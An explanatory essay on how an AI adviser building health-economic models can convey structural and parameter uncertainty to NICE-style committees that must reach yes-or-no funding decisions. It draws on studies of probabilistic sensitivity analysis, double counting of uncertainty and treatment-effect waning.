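# How AI advisers should present model uncertainty to committees that need one number

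## Threshold decisions and the kinds of uncertainty behind one number

A threshold decision is a yes-or-no choice made by comparing an estimate with a cut-off. Health technology assessment (HTA), the official evaluation of whether a treatment or device is worth paying for, relies on such decisions. A committee compares a new drug's cost per unit of health gained with the most the health service will normally pay, then recommends or rejects the drug. The cost estimate usually comes from a computer model, since a trial may follow patients for only two or three years while the costs and benefits continue for decades.

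In late 2026 an AI system can act as an AI adviser, which builds the model, runs it and writes the summary that the committee reads. The adviser has to supply a headline number, the single estimate that the committee will compare with the threshold, and make clear how much that number depends on choices made in building the model. The usual error bars leave out most of that dependence because they show how the result changes with the inputs while the model's design stays fixed.

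### Why a committee needs one number

England's committees work for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS). Regulations oblige NHS bodies to fund a treatment that NICE recommends, normally within three months, according to the manual for its committees (NICE, 2022, last updated 31 March 2026). A hospital must either fund a drug or not, however uncertain the evidence is. The committee can also limit a drug to certain patients, or allow it for up to five years while the NHS collects more evidence, but these rulings must also be definite enough for someone to act on.

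Consistency is another reason. NICE wants its committees to judge value the same way from one evaluation to the next, as far as they can, and a committee that looks at a migraine drug one month and a leukaemia drug the next needs a common scale to do that. A recorded calculation also helps with appeals. The organisations that NICE formally consults on a drug can challenge the final draft of its guidance or the process behind it, and these disputes are easier to settle when both sides can rerun the calculation.

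### QALYs, ICERs and net benefit

The common scale for health is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by its quality. The modeller gives each state of health a weight, usually with perfect health at 1 and death at 0, and multiplies the time a patient spends in each state by its weight. Ten years at 0.7 make 7 QALYs, and so do seven years in perfect health. Patients describe their health on a standard questionnaire, and a sample of the public supplies the weights.

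The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra QALYs it gives, both measured against the care that patients would otherwise get. Net benefit puts the same quantities into pounds:

net benefit = (extra QALYs × threshold) − extra cost

A positive net benefit means that the treatment is worth funding at that threshold. When a treatment adds both cost and health, net benefit and the ICER always agree. In other cases the ICER can mislead. A drug that costs £10,000 more and gives patients half a QALY less has an ICER of −£20,000, and so does a drug that saves £10,000 and gives them half a QALY more. Net benefit is negative for the first drug and positive for the second. It can also be averaged sensibly over many runs of a model, which ratios cannot, so the rest of this section mostly uses net benefit.

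The threshold represents what the money would otherwise buy. The NHS has a fixed budget, so a costly new drug displaces care for somebody else, and ideally the threshold would equal the cost per QALY of the care displaced. NICE doesn't have enough information on the competing programmes to set that figure, so it uses a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY (£100,000 for certain treatments for very rare diseases). Below £25,000, the committee normally bases its decision on the cost-effectiveness estimate (the ICER). As the ICER rises through the range, the committee must explicitly consider how certain the estimate is, benefits that the QALY misses and health inequalities. Above £35,000 it needs an increasingly strong case, but no ICER leads automatically to approval or rejection.

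The range is recent, and NICE did not choose it. The government announced on 1 December 2025 that the old range of £20,000 to £30,000 would go up, a change that NICE (2025) expected to add three to five recommendations a year to the 70 or so it already made. If a drug already being appraised failed under the old range but might pass under the new one, NICE (2025) planned to pause the appraisal, then add £5,000 to the threshold with no further committee discussion. The decision on a drug could therefore change from no to yes with no change to its model. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government to implement changes to NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* (2026), a considerable number of those who answered the government's consultation opposed giving ministers a power to direct the threshold.

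### One drug, three models

The running example is an invented drug that costs £20,000 more per patient than current care. The committee's threshold is £30,000 per QALY, the middle of NICE's range. The trial found a benefit, but three modellers could agree about everything that happened during the trial and still disagree about what happens after it ended.

| Model | Assumption about the effect | Extra QALYs | ICER | Net benefit at £30,000 |
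|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lasts for life | 1.0 | £20,000 | +£10,000 |
| B | Fades | 0.6 | £33,333 | −£2,000 |
| C | Stops with the trial | 0.4 | £50,000 | −£8,000 |

Within each model the inputs are uncertain too, and net benefit is normally distributed around its average, with a standard deviation of £5,000. Under model A, 95% of results fall between about +£200 and +£19,800, and the drug has a 98% chance of being worth funding. That chance is 34% under model B and 5% under model C. An adviser that had built only model A would report an interval entirely above zero. The interval would be correct for model A, but it would not show the committee that two other defensible models favour rejecting the drug.

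(Model B is an awkward case in its own right. It fails at £30,000, but at £35,000, the top of NICE's range, its net benefit is +£1,000.)

### Where the doubt comes from

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values that go into a model, such as the drug's average effect during the trial or the price of a hospital stay, when the model's form is not in question. The £5,000 standard deviation in the example reflects this kind of uncertainty, which shrinks with more data of the same kind. Doubt about which of two studies should supply a value is also parameter uncertainty, though NICE lists it separately and wants analysts to repeat the analysis with each source.

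Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model itself, and the gap between A, B and C is an example. A trial of the same length with ten times the patients would barely narrow that gap, because two curves can fit three years of data equally well and diverge by year ten. The three assumptions are ordinary. For projecting a drug's effect past the end of a trial, NICE suggests scenarios in which the effect stops or fades, continues for as long as patients take the drug, or, if clinically plausible, outlasts the treatment.

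Variation between patients differs from uncertainty about the drug because it would remain even if everyone knew everything about the drug. Suppose a treatment cuts the risk of a stroke by a quarter. It takes one patient from 40% to 30% and another from 4% to 3%, so at the same price it may be good value for the first and poor value for the second. The committee needs separate estimates for the two groups rather than wider error bars, and it may recommend the drug for only one of them. NICE is wary of subgroups found by searching the data afterwards, because some will appear by chance alone, and an AI adviser that can quickly test hundreds of subgroups will find many of these.

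Value choices enter the model as numbers, like parameters, but no trial could reveal their true values. The standard case is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce future costs and benefits to express them in today's terms. NICE's reference rate is 3.5% for both, though NICE will consider 1.5% in special circumstances. A QALY gained in 20 years counts as 0.50 today at 3.5% and 0.74 at 1.5%. In the example, a lower rate would help model A most because its benefits arrive latest.

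*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) gives the formula behind the UK Treasury's 3.5% discount rate as r = δ + μg + L. In it, δ (0.5%) is a pure preference for having things sooner, g (2%) is expected growth in consumption per person, μ (1) is how fast extra money loses value as people get richer, and L (1%) allows for catastrophe. The rate therefore mixes forecasts with moral judgements. Evidence can correct the growth forecast, and Freeman and Groom think 2% is too high and propose 1.5%. But some economists argue on moral grounds that δ should be zero, out of fairness to people in the future. The review recommended 3%, including for health. University of York (2026) reported in November that the Treasury had cut its headline rate to that figure. NICE's manual still had 3.5% at its March update, and in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*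 a director of the consultancy said it was unclear what NICE bases its rate on.

Freeman and Groom also want the Treasury to stop testing results against alternative rates, because they think the present value should express one official view of social welfare. NICE is less strict. Either way, an AI adviser should not draw the discount rate from a probability distribution, as it might the price of a hospital stay. It should use the rate that the committee's rules prescribe and, where those rules allow a second rate, show that result separately.

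### What the standard analyses do

Probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA) deals with parameter uncertainty. The analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution that reflects the evidence for it, then runs the model repeatedly, typically thousands of times, drawing a new value for each input and recording the extra cost and extra QALYs. The average of the runs gives the estimate, and the share of runs with a positive net benefit gives the probability that the treatment is cost-effective. This estimate can differ from the result of running the model once with average inputs. For example, if patients die at a constant rate of either 5% or 15% a year, with equal odds, life expectancy is one divided by the rate, so it is either 20 or 6.7 years, which averages 13.3. The average rate of 10% gives only 10 years. PSA leaves the model's structure fixed, so every run of model A assumes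 that the effect lasts for life.

Scenario analysis changes an assumption, runs the model again and reports that result separately. An analyst who starts from model A would present B and C as scenarios. The analyst does not have to assign probabilities, so the committee gets +£10,000, −£2,000 and −£8,000 and has to weigh them itself. It can help to report a switching value, which is the value of an input, or the weight on a model, at which the decision changes. With £20,000 of extra cost and a £30,000 threshold, the drug breaks even at a gain of two-thirds of a QALY. A committee can ask a specialist whether the effect is likely to last long enough to produce that gain, without first choosing a model.

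Value of information is the expected gain from learning more before deciding. Another treatment might be worth either +£4,000 or −£2,000 per patient, with equal odds. On average it is worth £1,000, so a committee deciding today would fund it. A committee that could find out first would fund it in the good case and refuse it in the bad one, for an average of £2,000. The difference of £1,000 per patient is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the most that removing all modelled uncertainty could be worth. EVPI leaves out any uncertainty that isn't modelled, so if the analysis of the invented drug contained only model A, its EVPI would include nothing for finding out how long the effect lasts.

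### What an AI adviser changes

Researchers have tried AI systems on most of these tasks. Samur, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring The Feasibility Of Generative Artificial Intelligence In Replicating Health Economic Models*, used a platform built on GPT-4, by now an old model, to rebuild a published model of ulcerative colitis, and it extracted the costs and quality-of-life inputs effectively. Hawkins, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing cost-effectiveness models to life*, set ChatGPT 5.0 to turn the PDF of a published antidepressant model into working code, with the aim that analysts could then adapt it to local prices and comparators. *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026) is about giving an AI agent the slow job of tuning a model's unmeasured inputs until its output matches observed figures such as deaths by age. (Modellers call this calibration.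 Forecasters use the word for something else, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated things turn out true, and that is the sense that matters for an adviser's advice.)

An AI adviser that calculates accurately may be less reliable at other parts of the task. Enriquez et al. (2026), in *Updating CMV protocols in lung transplant patients*, found that Microsoft Copilot ran the economic analysis of infection-prevention strategies accurately and suggested useful, unrequested analyses, but the clinical protocol it wrote was not fit for immediate use.

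By late 2026 an AI adviser can build a model from the published papers, rerun it under many different structures and draft the brief. A human team with time for five scenarios had to choose which ones mattered. An AI adviser can produce five hundred with almost no extra effort, but no committee will read that many, so the limit is now the committee's attention.

That makes it easy for a committee to ignore the adviser. Faced with a very wide range or a very long brief, members may fall back on their first impressions or the manufacturer's figure. They can also trust the adviser too much, mistaking +£10,000 for a measurement because it comes with a neat interval and fluent prose. The committee should aim for appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Members can do that only if the brief helps them tell when the advice is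 likely to be wrong. For the invented drug, the most useful point to include is that the answer depends on how long the effect lasts, because a specialist on the committee may know more about that than the adviser does.

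## How health committees have used probabilistic analysis

An AI adviser that gives a committee a probability alongside its main estimate does what human analysts have done for two decades. In April 2004, NICE made probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA) compulsory in its guide to appraisal methods. Researchers have since reviewed the committees' decisions to find out what they did with the results.

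### The case for the requirement

Claxton, Sculpher and colleagues (2005) defended the new rule in *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis for NICE technology assessment*, starting from the decisions that NICE has to make. To choose between treatments, a committee needs each one's expected costs and health gains, and a single run with average inputs can give wrong values for these, as in the life-expectancy example above. To judge whether the evidence is good enough, or whether someone should pay for more research, the committee also needs to know how likely its decision is to be wrong. Changing one input at a time can't provide the expected values or that probability.

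Economists call that older method deterministic sensitivity analysis. The analyst changes an input by hand, such as the price of a hospital stay, runs the model again and reports the new ICER. This shows how much the input affects the result, but not how likely the change is. PSA accounts for likelihood, but it varies all the inputs at once, so a reader can't easily see which ones the result depends on, and committees turned out to care a great deal about that.

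### What committees did with the results

Andronis, Barton and Bryan (2009), in *Sensitivity analysis in economic evaluation*, audited NICE's 15 most recent appraisals in which a university team, rather than a company, supplied the analysis. All 15 teams ran deterministic analyses, and 13 also ran a probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA). Only one team clearly explained its choice of probability distributions, and only one allowed for correlations between inputs. Correlations matter because patients who stay on a drug for longer usually cost more to treat and benefit more. A PSA that draws costs and benefits independently will include runs that combine the costs of long treatment with the benefits of short treatment, so the spread of results will be wrong.

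Andronis and colleagues then read the part of each guidance document where the committee explains its reasoning. Only two of the 15 gave a range of ICERs there, and both ranges came from deterministic analyses. The range for ezetimibe, a cholesterol drug, was £24,000 to £43,000 per QALY. For Alzheimer's drugs, the committee asked for extra model runs. Adding a small quality-of-life gain for carers gave a range of £36,000 to £50,000, and adding an effect on behavioural symptoms lowered this to £31,000 to £43,000. Splitting patients by severity gave £23,000 to £35,000 for moderate disease and £56,000 to £72,000 for mild disease.

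Inhaled insulin was a similar case. It was poor value for most people with diabetes, but the modelling showed that a quality-of-life gain of 0.04 would bring the ICER below £25,000. The committee thought that people with a marked and persistent fear of injections probably gained that much, and accepted that the treatment could be cost-effective for them. That analysis did not include a PSA.

In an appraisal of hormone treatments for early breast cancer, the committee had to consider what happens to the benefit in the long run, much as with the invented drug. The university team had included a "benefits maintained" scenario among its sensitivity analyses. Clinical specialists told the committee that this scenario was the most relevant, so the committee based its discussion on it and noted that the ICER stayed below £20,000 for every way of using the drugs. The committee settled this structural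 question on expert advice, and the guidance gives no sign that PSA helped with the choice.

In two appraisals, the committee gave uncertainty as a reason for rejecting ezetimibe in combination with a statin and a group of arthritis drugs for patients who had tried only one conventional treatment. The arthritis team hadn't run a probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA) either. The committee was worried about how arthritis would progress over the long term, on which it had few data.

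These documents are imperfect evidence. NICE's staff write them after the meeting, and PSA results appear in an earlier part that summarises the evidence, so members may have taken more notice of them than the reasoning suggests. Andronis and colleagues also reanalysed interviews with 28 committee members, which a research team had carried out in 2003/4. Most took place before the new guide appeared, so they show members' attitudes when PSA was introduced rather than its effect. The interviewers had asked about economic evidence in general, and 17 of the 28 members never brought up uncertainty. All six methodologists (health economists, statisticians and the like) mentioned it, but only three of the 13 doctors did.

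Members who discussed the subject liked deterministic analysis because it showed which one or two assumptions could change the decision, and therefore what to ask the experts. One complained that once a committee has settled on a model, people believe it "as if it's gospel". PSA had strong supporters too. One member imagined two drugs. The first had an ICER of £28,000, but the true figure might be anywhere from £12,000 to £60,000. The second had an ICER of £31,000, and the true figure almost certainly lay between £28,000 and £33,000. The member thought the second drug might be the smaller risk despite its higher ICER.

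Others distrusted the intervals. Teams put distributions on some inputs and left others fixed, so the results looked more certain than they were. One member cited a drug that takes six hours to infuse. Hospitals might have to build extra facilities for it, which the model did not account for. Members also told the interviewers that few people, including health economists, knew how to use acceptability curves, the standard graphs of PSA results.

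Testing has been weak in South Korea as well as in England. Bae, Lee and Bae (2022), in *How Sensitive is Sensitivity Analysis?*, reviewed 50 submissions that drug companies made between 2014 and 2018, when PSA was optional there, and found that 18 included one. Of the ranges that companies tested for their inputs, 48% were arbitrary, such as 20% either way, and only 14% were 95% confidence intervals. Only 19 submissions tried a different method of projecting results past the end of the trial. Doing so typically moved the ICER by about 12%, compared with 46% in an earlier study that used invented data. Bae and colleagues doubted that companies had tested a wide enough range, and pointed out that a company has reason to play down uncertainty if uncertainty leads to refusal.

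### Testing the 40% rule

If committees seldom mentioned PSA, they might still have followed it. Adalsteinsson and Toumi (2013), in *Benefits of probabilistic sensitivity analysis*, compared NICE's decisions with the stated probability that each treatment was cost-effective. They reported that committees tended to recommend treatments with a probability of 40% or more and to refuse the rest, and they advised companies to pay more attention to PSA. (Adalsteinsson worked for the drug company Novo Nordisk, and Toumi consulted for drug companies and public authorities.)

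The study found a usable probability for only 31 decisions, although NICE had published more than 250 appraisals by January 2012, when the search was done. About two-thirds of the assessments had no such figure. The study's table lists all 31 decisions, so anyone can try other cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Refused below it | Recommended at or above it | Decisions sorted correctly (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
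| 20% | 6 | 19 | 25 |
| 30% | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| 40% | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| 50% | 10 | 14 | 24 |

Recommending everything would have got 19 right, so the probability does carry information. But the data don't identify a particular cut-off between 20% and 50%, and 40% isn't the best of the four cut-offs.

The probabilities also aren't all comparable, because they refer to thresholds from £15,000 to £70,000 per QALY. Where a report gave several, Adalsteinsson and Toumi ranked the drug by its probability at the lowest threshold. Somatropin, a growth hormone that NICE recommended, looks like an exception because it is ranked by its 22% probability at £20,000. At £30,000 the probability was 95%. The 40% rule correctly classifies 17 of the 22 decisions that have a probability at £30,000.

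In all four refusals above the cut-off, the committee found the economic evidence, the model or the calculation of the ICER too uncertain. One was dasatinib, a leukaemia drug with an 81% chance of being cost-effective. A probability from PSA holds only if the model is right, so a committee that doubts the model has no reason to accept the 81%.

A deeper difficulty, which Adalsteinsson and Toumi partly acknowledge, is that the ICER and the probability move together, so a pattern in one will show up in the other. The invented drug's net benefit has a standard deviation of £5,000 within each model, so a 40% chance of being worth funding corresponds to an average net benefit of about −£1,270. For a drug that costs £20,000 more than current care, that is an ICER of about £32,000. A committee that ignored the PSA and accepted ICERs up to £32,000 would make the same decisions as one that required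 at least a 40% chance.

To separate the effect of uncertainty on decisions from the effect of the ICER itself, a study would have to compare drugs with similar ICERs but very different uncertainty around them. Adalsteinsson and Toumi had too few cases to do this and ran no statistical model. Their claim that PSA is critical to decision-makers therefore goes beyond their evidence.

### What predicts a NICE decision

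A much larger study suggests that NICE's decisions depend mainly on the ICER. Dakin, Devlin and colleagues (2013), in *The Influence of Cost-effectiveness and Other Factors on NICE Decisions*, split 229 appraisals published by the end of 2011 into 763 decisions, each about one treatment for one group of patients. A consortium of drug companies funded the study. About 430 decisions had an ICER that the statistical models could use, and the ICER alone predicted 82% of them correctly. Always guessing "recommended" would have scored about 67%. Adding clinical evidence, type of disease, year and many other factors raised the figure to at most 87%, but Dakin and colleagues measured this on the same decisions they had used to fit the models, which overstates the models' accuracy.

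Dakin and colleagues found that whether anyone had run a probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA) made no statistically significant difference to committees' decisions. This is a weak test of PSA's influence because it ignores the results of the analysis. They decided against using those results because they would have had to drop every decision without a PSA and choose a threshold at which to read off the probability that the treatment was cost-effective.

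Uncertainty did influence some refusals. The ICER alone correctly predicted 93% of recommendations but only 59% of refusals, so committees often turned down drugs that looked cost-effective. Dakin and colleagues re-examined 22 refusals that their models had predicted would be approvals. In nine of them, the committee had used the economic model but judged, because of uncertainty, that the true ICER was substantially higher than reported, without stating in the guidance how much higher.

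They also estimated how much a visible range lowers a treatment's chance of approval. With a single plausible ICER, a treatment had an even chance of approval at about £48,000 per QALY. If the ICER could plausibly be £10,000 higher or lower, the even chance came at about £43,500. This estimate is uncertain, since the effect of the range fell just short of statistical significance in a simpler version of the model (p = 0.07). Both figures are also well above NICE's stated range at the time, £20,000 to £30,000, perhaps because of considerations that the models didn't capture.

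Together with the audit, this suggests that doubt usually affected decisions through members' opinion of the ICER rather than through the probability from PSA. However, nearly all of this evidence is at least 15 years old, and NICE has since rewritten its rules.

### What NICE asks for now

In its current manual, NICE wants committees to receive an overall assessment of uncertainty. The assessment should describe how much each kind of uncertainty, including parameter and structural uncertainty, affects the result and whether the analyses have captured it adequately. It should also identify any uncertainty that more evidence or expert input is unlikely to reduce. The model has to quantify decision uncertainty, which NICE defines as the probability that the committee would decide differently if it knew the true cost-effectiveness.

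Under NICE's guidance, the committee's preferred estimate should come from a probabilistic analysis where possible, unless the model is linear. Analysts who use a deterministic estimate must justify it. Scenario analyses should normally be probabilistic too, though NICE accepts that this may be impractical when there are many of them. Analysts report average costs, QALYs and ICERs, along with the probabilities that the treatment is and is not cost-effective at £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY.

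NICE requires analysts to document their structural assumptions, give the evidence for them and run separate analyses of a representative range of plausible scenarios. Implausible scenarios are useful only for showing that an uncertainty doesn't matter. If even absurdly high and low costs for a procedure leave the conclusion unchanged, the committee can disregard uncertainty about that cost. NICE also allows analysts to include structural uncertainty in the probabilistic model by averaging several models, provided that they document the weights and any expert advice behind them.

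Deterministic analysis is still useful because it shows which inputs matter most, as committee members said in 2003/4. Analysts can report a switching value for an input that is both influential and very uncertain, and should say how far that value is from the current best estimate. NICE warns against doing this for an input closely correlated with other influential ones, because in reality it wouldn't change alone.

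Under their own rules, committees are normally more cautious about recommending a treatment when they are less certain about the evidence, and they want more certainty as the cost to the NHS rises. They must weigh the likelihood of a wrong decision and its consequences for patients and the NHS. If they refuse a drug whose ICER is below £25,000, they must say whether they doubted the inputs, the certainty of the estimate, or both. They can accept more uncertainty where evidence is hard to collect, as with rare diseases, children, and innovative and complex technologies. The rules set no minimum probability, at 40% or any other level.

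### Counting the same doubt twice

Under these rules, doubt can affect a decision at two points. It can influence which assumptions the committee prefers, and so the ICER, and then where in the range the committee sets the highest ICER it will accept. A committee that responds to the same doubt at both points is double counting it.

Suppose a drug adds £14,000 to the cost of care. The best estimate of its benefit is 0.7 QALYs, which gives an ICER of £20,000. Because the evidence is thin, a cautious assumption puts the benefit at 0.5 QALYs and the ICER at £28,000. The drug passes at a threshold of £30,000 on either figure. If the committee also responds to the thin evidence by lowering the threshold to £25,000, the drug still passes on the best estimate but fails on the cautious one. Economists disagree about whether a public body should be cautious about risk at all, but even someone who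 favours caution can object to counting the same uncertainty twice.

The figures on how often double counting happens come from the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug companies' trade body, which asks its members about each appraisal once it has finished. According to its *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (October 2025), companies saw double counting in 7 of the 35 appraisals (20%) for which they answered the question. Double counting meant that the committee made risk-averse assumptions about parameters and also used a threshold at the lower end of the range, which was then £20,000 to £30,000.

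The same survey found that companies reported a threshold below £24,000 in 45 of 81 appraisals of single drugs. The ICER that the committee used was clear in 78 appraisals. In 46 of those, it was closer to the estimate of the evidence assessment group, the independent team that reviews the company's submission, than to the company's own. That share rose from 55% in 2023–24 to 70% in 2024–25.

The ABPI campaigns for NICE to approve more medicines, and its data are the opinions of the companies whose products were under review. It acknowledges that it can't rule out bias in which appraisals companies chose to describe in detail. Its definition also covers cases where a committee doesn't count the same doubt twice. For example, a committee might make a cautious assumption about how long a drug's effect lasts, then lower the threshold for a separate reason, such as the trial enrolling patients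 unlike those in the NHS. An assumption that looks risk-averse to a company may also just be the more likely one.

The same objection applies to Panigrahi, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into NICE's Approach to Uncertainties in Health Technology Appraisals*. All four work for Pfizer. They looked at 30 appraisals from the second half of 2023 and found that committees sided with the evidence assessment group on most of the key issues. Panigrahi and colleagues thought this might lead NICE to undervalue new medicines. But the company chooses the assumptions in its submission and has an interest in favourable ones, so an independent reviewer would often disagree with it even if nobody were being too cautious. Showing that committees were too cautious would require following the drugs for years and finding that they did better than the committees had assumed.

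NICE has answered the charge of double counting only indirectly. During 2024 it invited suggestions for changes to its manual, and one was to be more open about how it assesses uncertainty and how this affects its use of the threshold. According to the minutes of NICE's *Modular updates Selection and Oversight Panel (MSOP)*, the panel left the idea off its shortlist in December 2024. Internal work was already under way, and the panel thought the subject belonged in a wider discussion about whether all of NICE's committees use the threshold consistently. The minutes record no position on whether the charge is correct. Much earlier, Andronis and colleagues had concluded that the apparent link between high uncertainty and refusal needed further discussion.

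(The higher range now in force doesn't remove the problem. A committee can still choose cautious assumptions and then stay at £25,000.)

### The update on structural uncertainty

The same panel did shortlist a proposal on structural uncertainty, which aimed to help committees ask for structural scenarios and base decisions on them, so that an appraisal need not stop because someone judges the model "not fit for purpose". In February 2025 the panel rated the proposal as high priority but not feasible with available resources. It chose two others, one on a new way of scoring quality of life and one on surrogate endpoints (early measures, such as tumour growth, that stand in for outcomes like survival). The panel expected internal work to solve part of the structural uncertainty problem, said NICE could consider commissioning outside work, and carried the proposal over to the next round.

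That round brought 17 suggestions. By April 2026, according to NICE's *Modular updates* page, the panel had recommended two and NICE had prioritised only one, on carers' quality of life. NICE takes on only as many each year as it has capacity for. So analysts are still told in general terms to explore plausible structures, with little detail on how to choose them or what the committee should do when they give different results.

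### Lessons for an AI adviser

An adviser should run the PSA and take its headline number from it, but shouldn't expect that number to settle the committee's decision. In the dasatinib decision, a high probability counted for little because the committee doubted the model behind it. The adviser should therefore give the model and threshold with each probability. For the invented drug, it would report 98% under model A at a threshold of £30,000, alongside the figures for models B and C.

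A committee member interviewed in 2003/4 blamed the missing probabilistic work on a lack of capacity among the assessment teams. Lack of capacity is a much weaker excuse for an AI adviser, which can record the evidence behind every distribution, test for correlations and run a full PSA under every structural scenario. It could also rerun the model during a meeting, as the Alzheimer's committee had to ask NICE's staff to do. A committee that dislikes one assumption would then have less reason to reject the whole model. But the adviser has to show that it chose its ranges for a reason, or it will quickly produce arbitrary ones like those in the Korean submissions, in greater numbers.

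An adviser could help committees avoid double counting by stating, for each major doubt, whether the headline number already allows for it and by how much. If the committee adopts model B because it isn't sure that the drug's effect will last, net benefit falls from +£10,000 to −£2,000 per patient, so this doubt has already reduced it by £12,000. Members who then want to use a threshold of £25,000 rather than £30,000 should be able to name a different reason. If they can't, the lower threshold would take off another £3,000 for a doubt they have already counted.

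## Listing the plausible models

An AI adviser can account only for the uncertainties it has identified, so its first task is to find the modeling choices that could change the committee's answer and build a model for each defensible way of making them.

NICE's general guidance offers little help with listing plausible models, and the proposed update on structural uncertainty stalled again in December 2025 because the panel expected the evidence to be insufficient.

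### A checklist for finding doubts

The TRUST tool is a grid that an analyst or reviewer fills in while building or checking a model. Grimm, Pouwels and colleagues (2019), in *Development and Validation of the TRansparent Uncertainty ASsessmenT (TRUST) Tool*, designed it for health economic models in the Netherlands and the UK. Its rows cover the parts of a model where uncertainty can arise, which are scope (which patients, which rival treatments, how many years), structure, selection of evidence, inputs, calculations and reported outcomes. Inputs take up five rows: the course of the disease, the drug's effect compared with the alternative, side effects, quality-of-life weights, and costs.

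The columns deal with the source of the doubt. For each row, the analyst answers yes or no to five questions:

- Is the presentation or justification unclear?
- Does the method break good practice or the official rules?
- Is the evidence imprecise, with small samples, wide intervals or short follow-up?
- Is it biased or indirect, for example because the trial enrolled a different kind of patient?
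- Is there no evidence at all?

Answering yes turns the cell red. The source of uncertainty matters because it suggests a remedy. A reviewer can ask the modeller to explain an unclear passage, and probabilistic sensitivity analysis can represent imprecision. Bias usually calls for scenarios or expert estimates, and where there are no data the analyst can try extreme scenarios.

The analyst then records whether the PSA reflects the doubt and whether any scenario covers it, and rates its likely impact on cost-effectiveness as high, low, none or unknown. "Unknown" turns the cell red, as does "likely high", so nobody can avoid a red cell by leaving a doubt uninvestigated. If an adviser had built only model A, the row for the drug's relative effect would show no data beyond the trial, nothing in the PSA, no scenario and a likely high impact.

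An early version also scored how severe each doubt was. Grimm and colleagues dropped the scores because different people gave different ones, scoring took a long time, and users might mistake a score for a measurement. An AI adviser could produce scores in seconds, but that would solve only the problem of time.

One of the six test cases was NICE's appraisal of pembrolizumab, an immune therapy, for Hodgkin lymphoma. The company's model assumed that all patients who had a donor stem-cell transplant had it at the same fixed time. This probably had a large effect on the result, but neither the probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA) nor the company's original scenarios tested it. The PSA did cover the estimate of survival after transplant, which came from a study of 13 patients. Across the six cases, some of the most influential uncertainties came from biased or indirect evidence, which PSA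 often leaves out.

Someone who already knows the model can fill in the grid in about an hour. However, the evidence for the tool consists of 11 interviews and six cases that its developers chose and worked through. Grimm and colleagues left it to later research to test whether the tool changes what committees think or do. Users may also need to agree on what the cells mean. For *Critical assessment of uncertainty in economic evaluations on influenza vaccines*, three reviewers in Spain wrote common definitions before they started, then agreed on the most relevant doubts through discussion.

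### Trying to model everything

A Dutch team tried to skip the sorting and put every doubt into the PSA of a model of peripheral arterial disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the blood supply, usually to the legs. The model compared aspirin alone with aspirin plus rivaroxaban, a blood thinner. *Health technology assessment of treatment for peripheral arterial disease* (Petersohn, 2021) summarises the original analysis, in which the combination cost €26,381 per QALY. That is little more than half the Dutch threshold of €50,000, but the probability that the combination was cost-effective was only 56%. For patients with coronary artery disease, the same combination cost more per QALY, €32,109, but the probability was 92%. A treatment whose ICER is further below the threshold can therefore be less likely to be cost-effective.

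In *Exploring the Feasibility of Comprehensive Uncertainty Assessment in Health Economic Modeling* (2021), Petersohn, Grimm and colleagues then identified the uncertainties in the arterial disease model and added as many as they could to the probabilistic sensitivity analysis. Experts supplied probability distributions for eight inputs on effectiveness, quality of life and cost. The team turned some structural uncertainties into inputs with distributions, explored the rest in scenarios, and averaged the scenario results.

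Petersohn and colleagues did not manage a complete assessment. They ran short of money and time, including clinical experts' time, and found too little guidance on questioning experts, combining the experts' answers with existing data and handling model structure. Many steps also depended on their own judgement. They still thought that analysts should assess uncertainty more fully than they usually do, but couldn't tell whether the benefits justify the effort.

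Clinicians' time would cost just as much with an AI adviser, so the adviser still has to work out which doubts are worth an hour of a specialist's time.

### How long a cancer drug keeps working

In NICE's appraisals, immune therapies for cancer raise the same question as the invented drug. Many trials stop treatment after one or two years, but the benefit may continue afterwards. Modellers have to decide whether the benefit fades over time (treatment-effect waning), when, and how quickly.

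*Treatment Effect Waning in Immuno-oncology Health Technology Assessments* (Taylor, Latimer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 18 NICE appraisals from 2017 to 2022. In 11 of them, the company included no waning in its base case (the model version it used for its main estimate). The table shows how waning changed the company's ICER in four of the 18. The last column uses the top of NICE's current range, which was lower at the time of the appraisals.

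| Drug and cancer | ICER with no waning added | ICER with waning | Does the choice cross £35,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pembrolizumab, Hodgkin lymphoma (2022) | £10,133 | £10,282 (fades over years 5 to 7) | No |
| Cemiplimab, skin (2022) | £26,263 | £36,162 (stops at 5 years) | Yes |
| Pembrolizumab, lung (2018) | £30,244 | £36,156 (stops at 5 years) | Yes |
| Pembrolizumab with axitinib, kidney (2020) | £59,292 | £133,900 (stops at 5 years) | No |

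Committees made different assumptions about how long the treatment effect lasts, even for the same drug and similar patients. Taylor and colleagues list three appraisals of pembrolizumab as a first treatment for the most common type of lung cancer. In 2018 the committee called the duration uncertain and considered several scenarios. In 2021 it accepted that the effect would fade gradually between years two and five. In 2022 it first preferred a sudden stop at three years, but settled for five when the company challenged it with newer data.

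Few of the appraisals justified the method. When a company or committee did give a reason, it was often that an earlier appraisal had used it. Trigg, Melendez-Torres and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment Effect Waning Assumptions*, also found that precedent was the most common reason for including waning in appraisals published between October 2021 and September 2023. Thirty of the 59 methods applied waning at five years.

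(Bristol Myers Squibb, which sells immune therapies for cancer, paid for the review by Taylor and colleagues and employed six of its ten authors. A company in that position has reason to want committees to justify waning case by case. The ICERs, though, come from NICE's published documents.)

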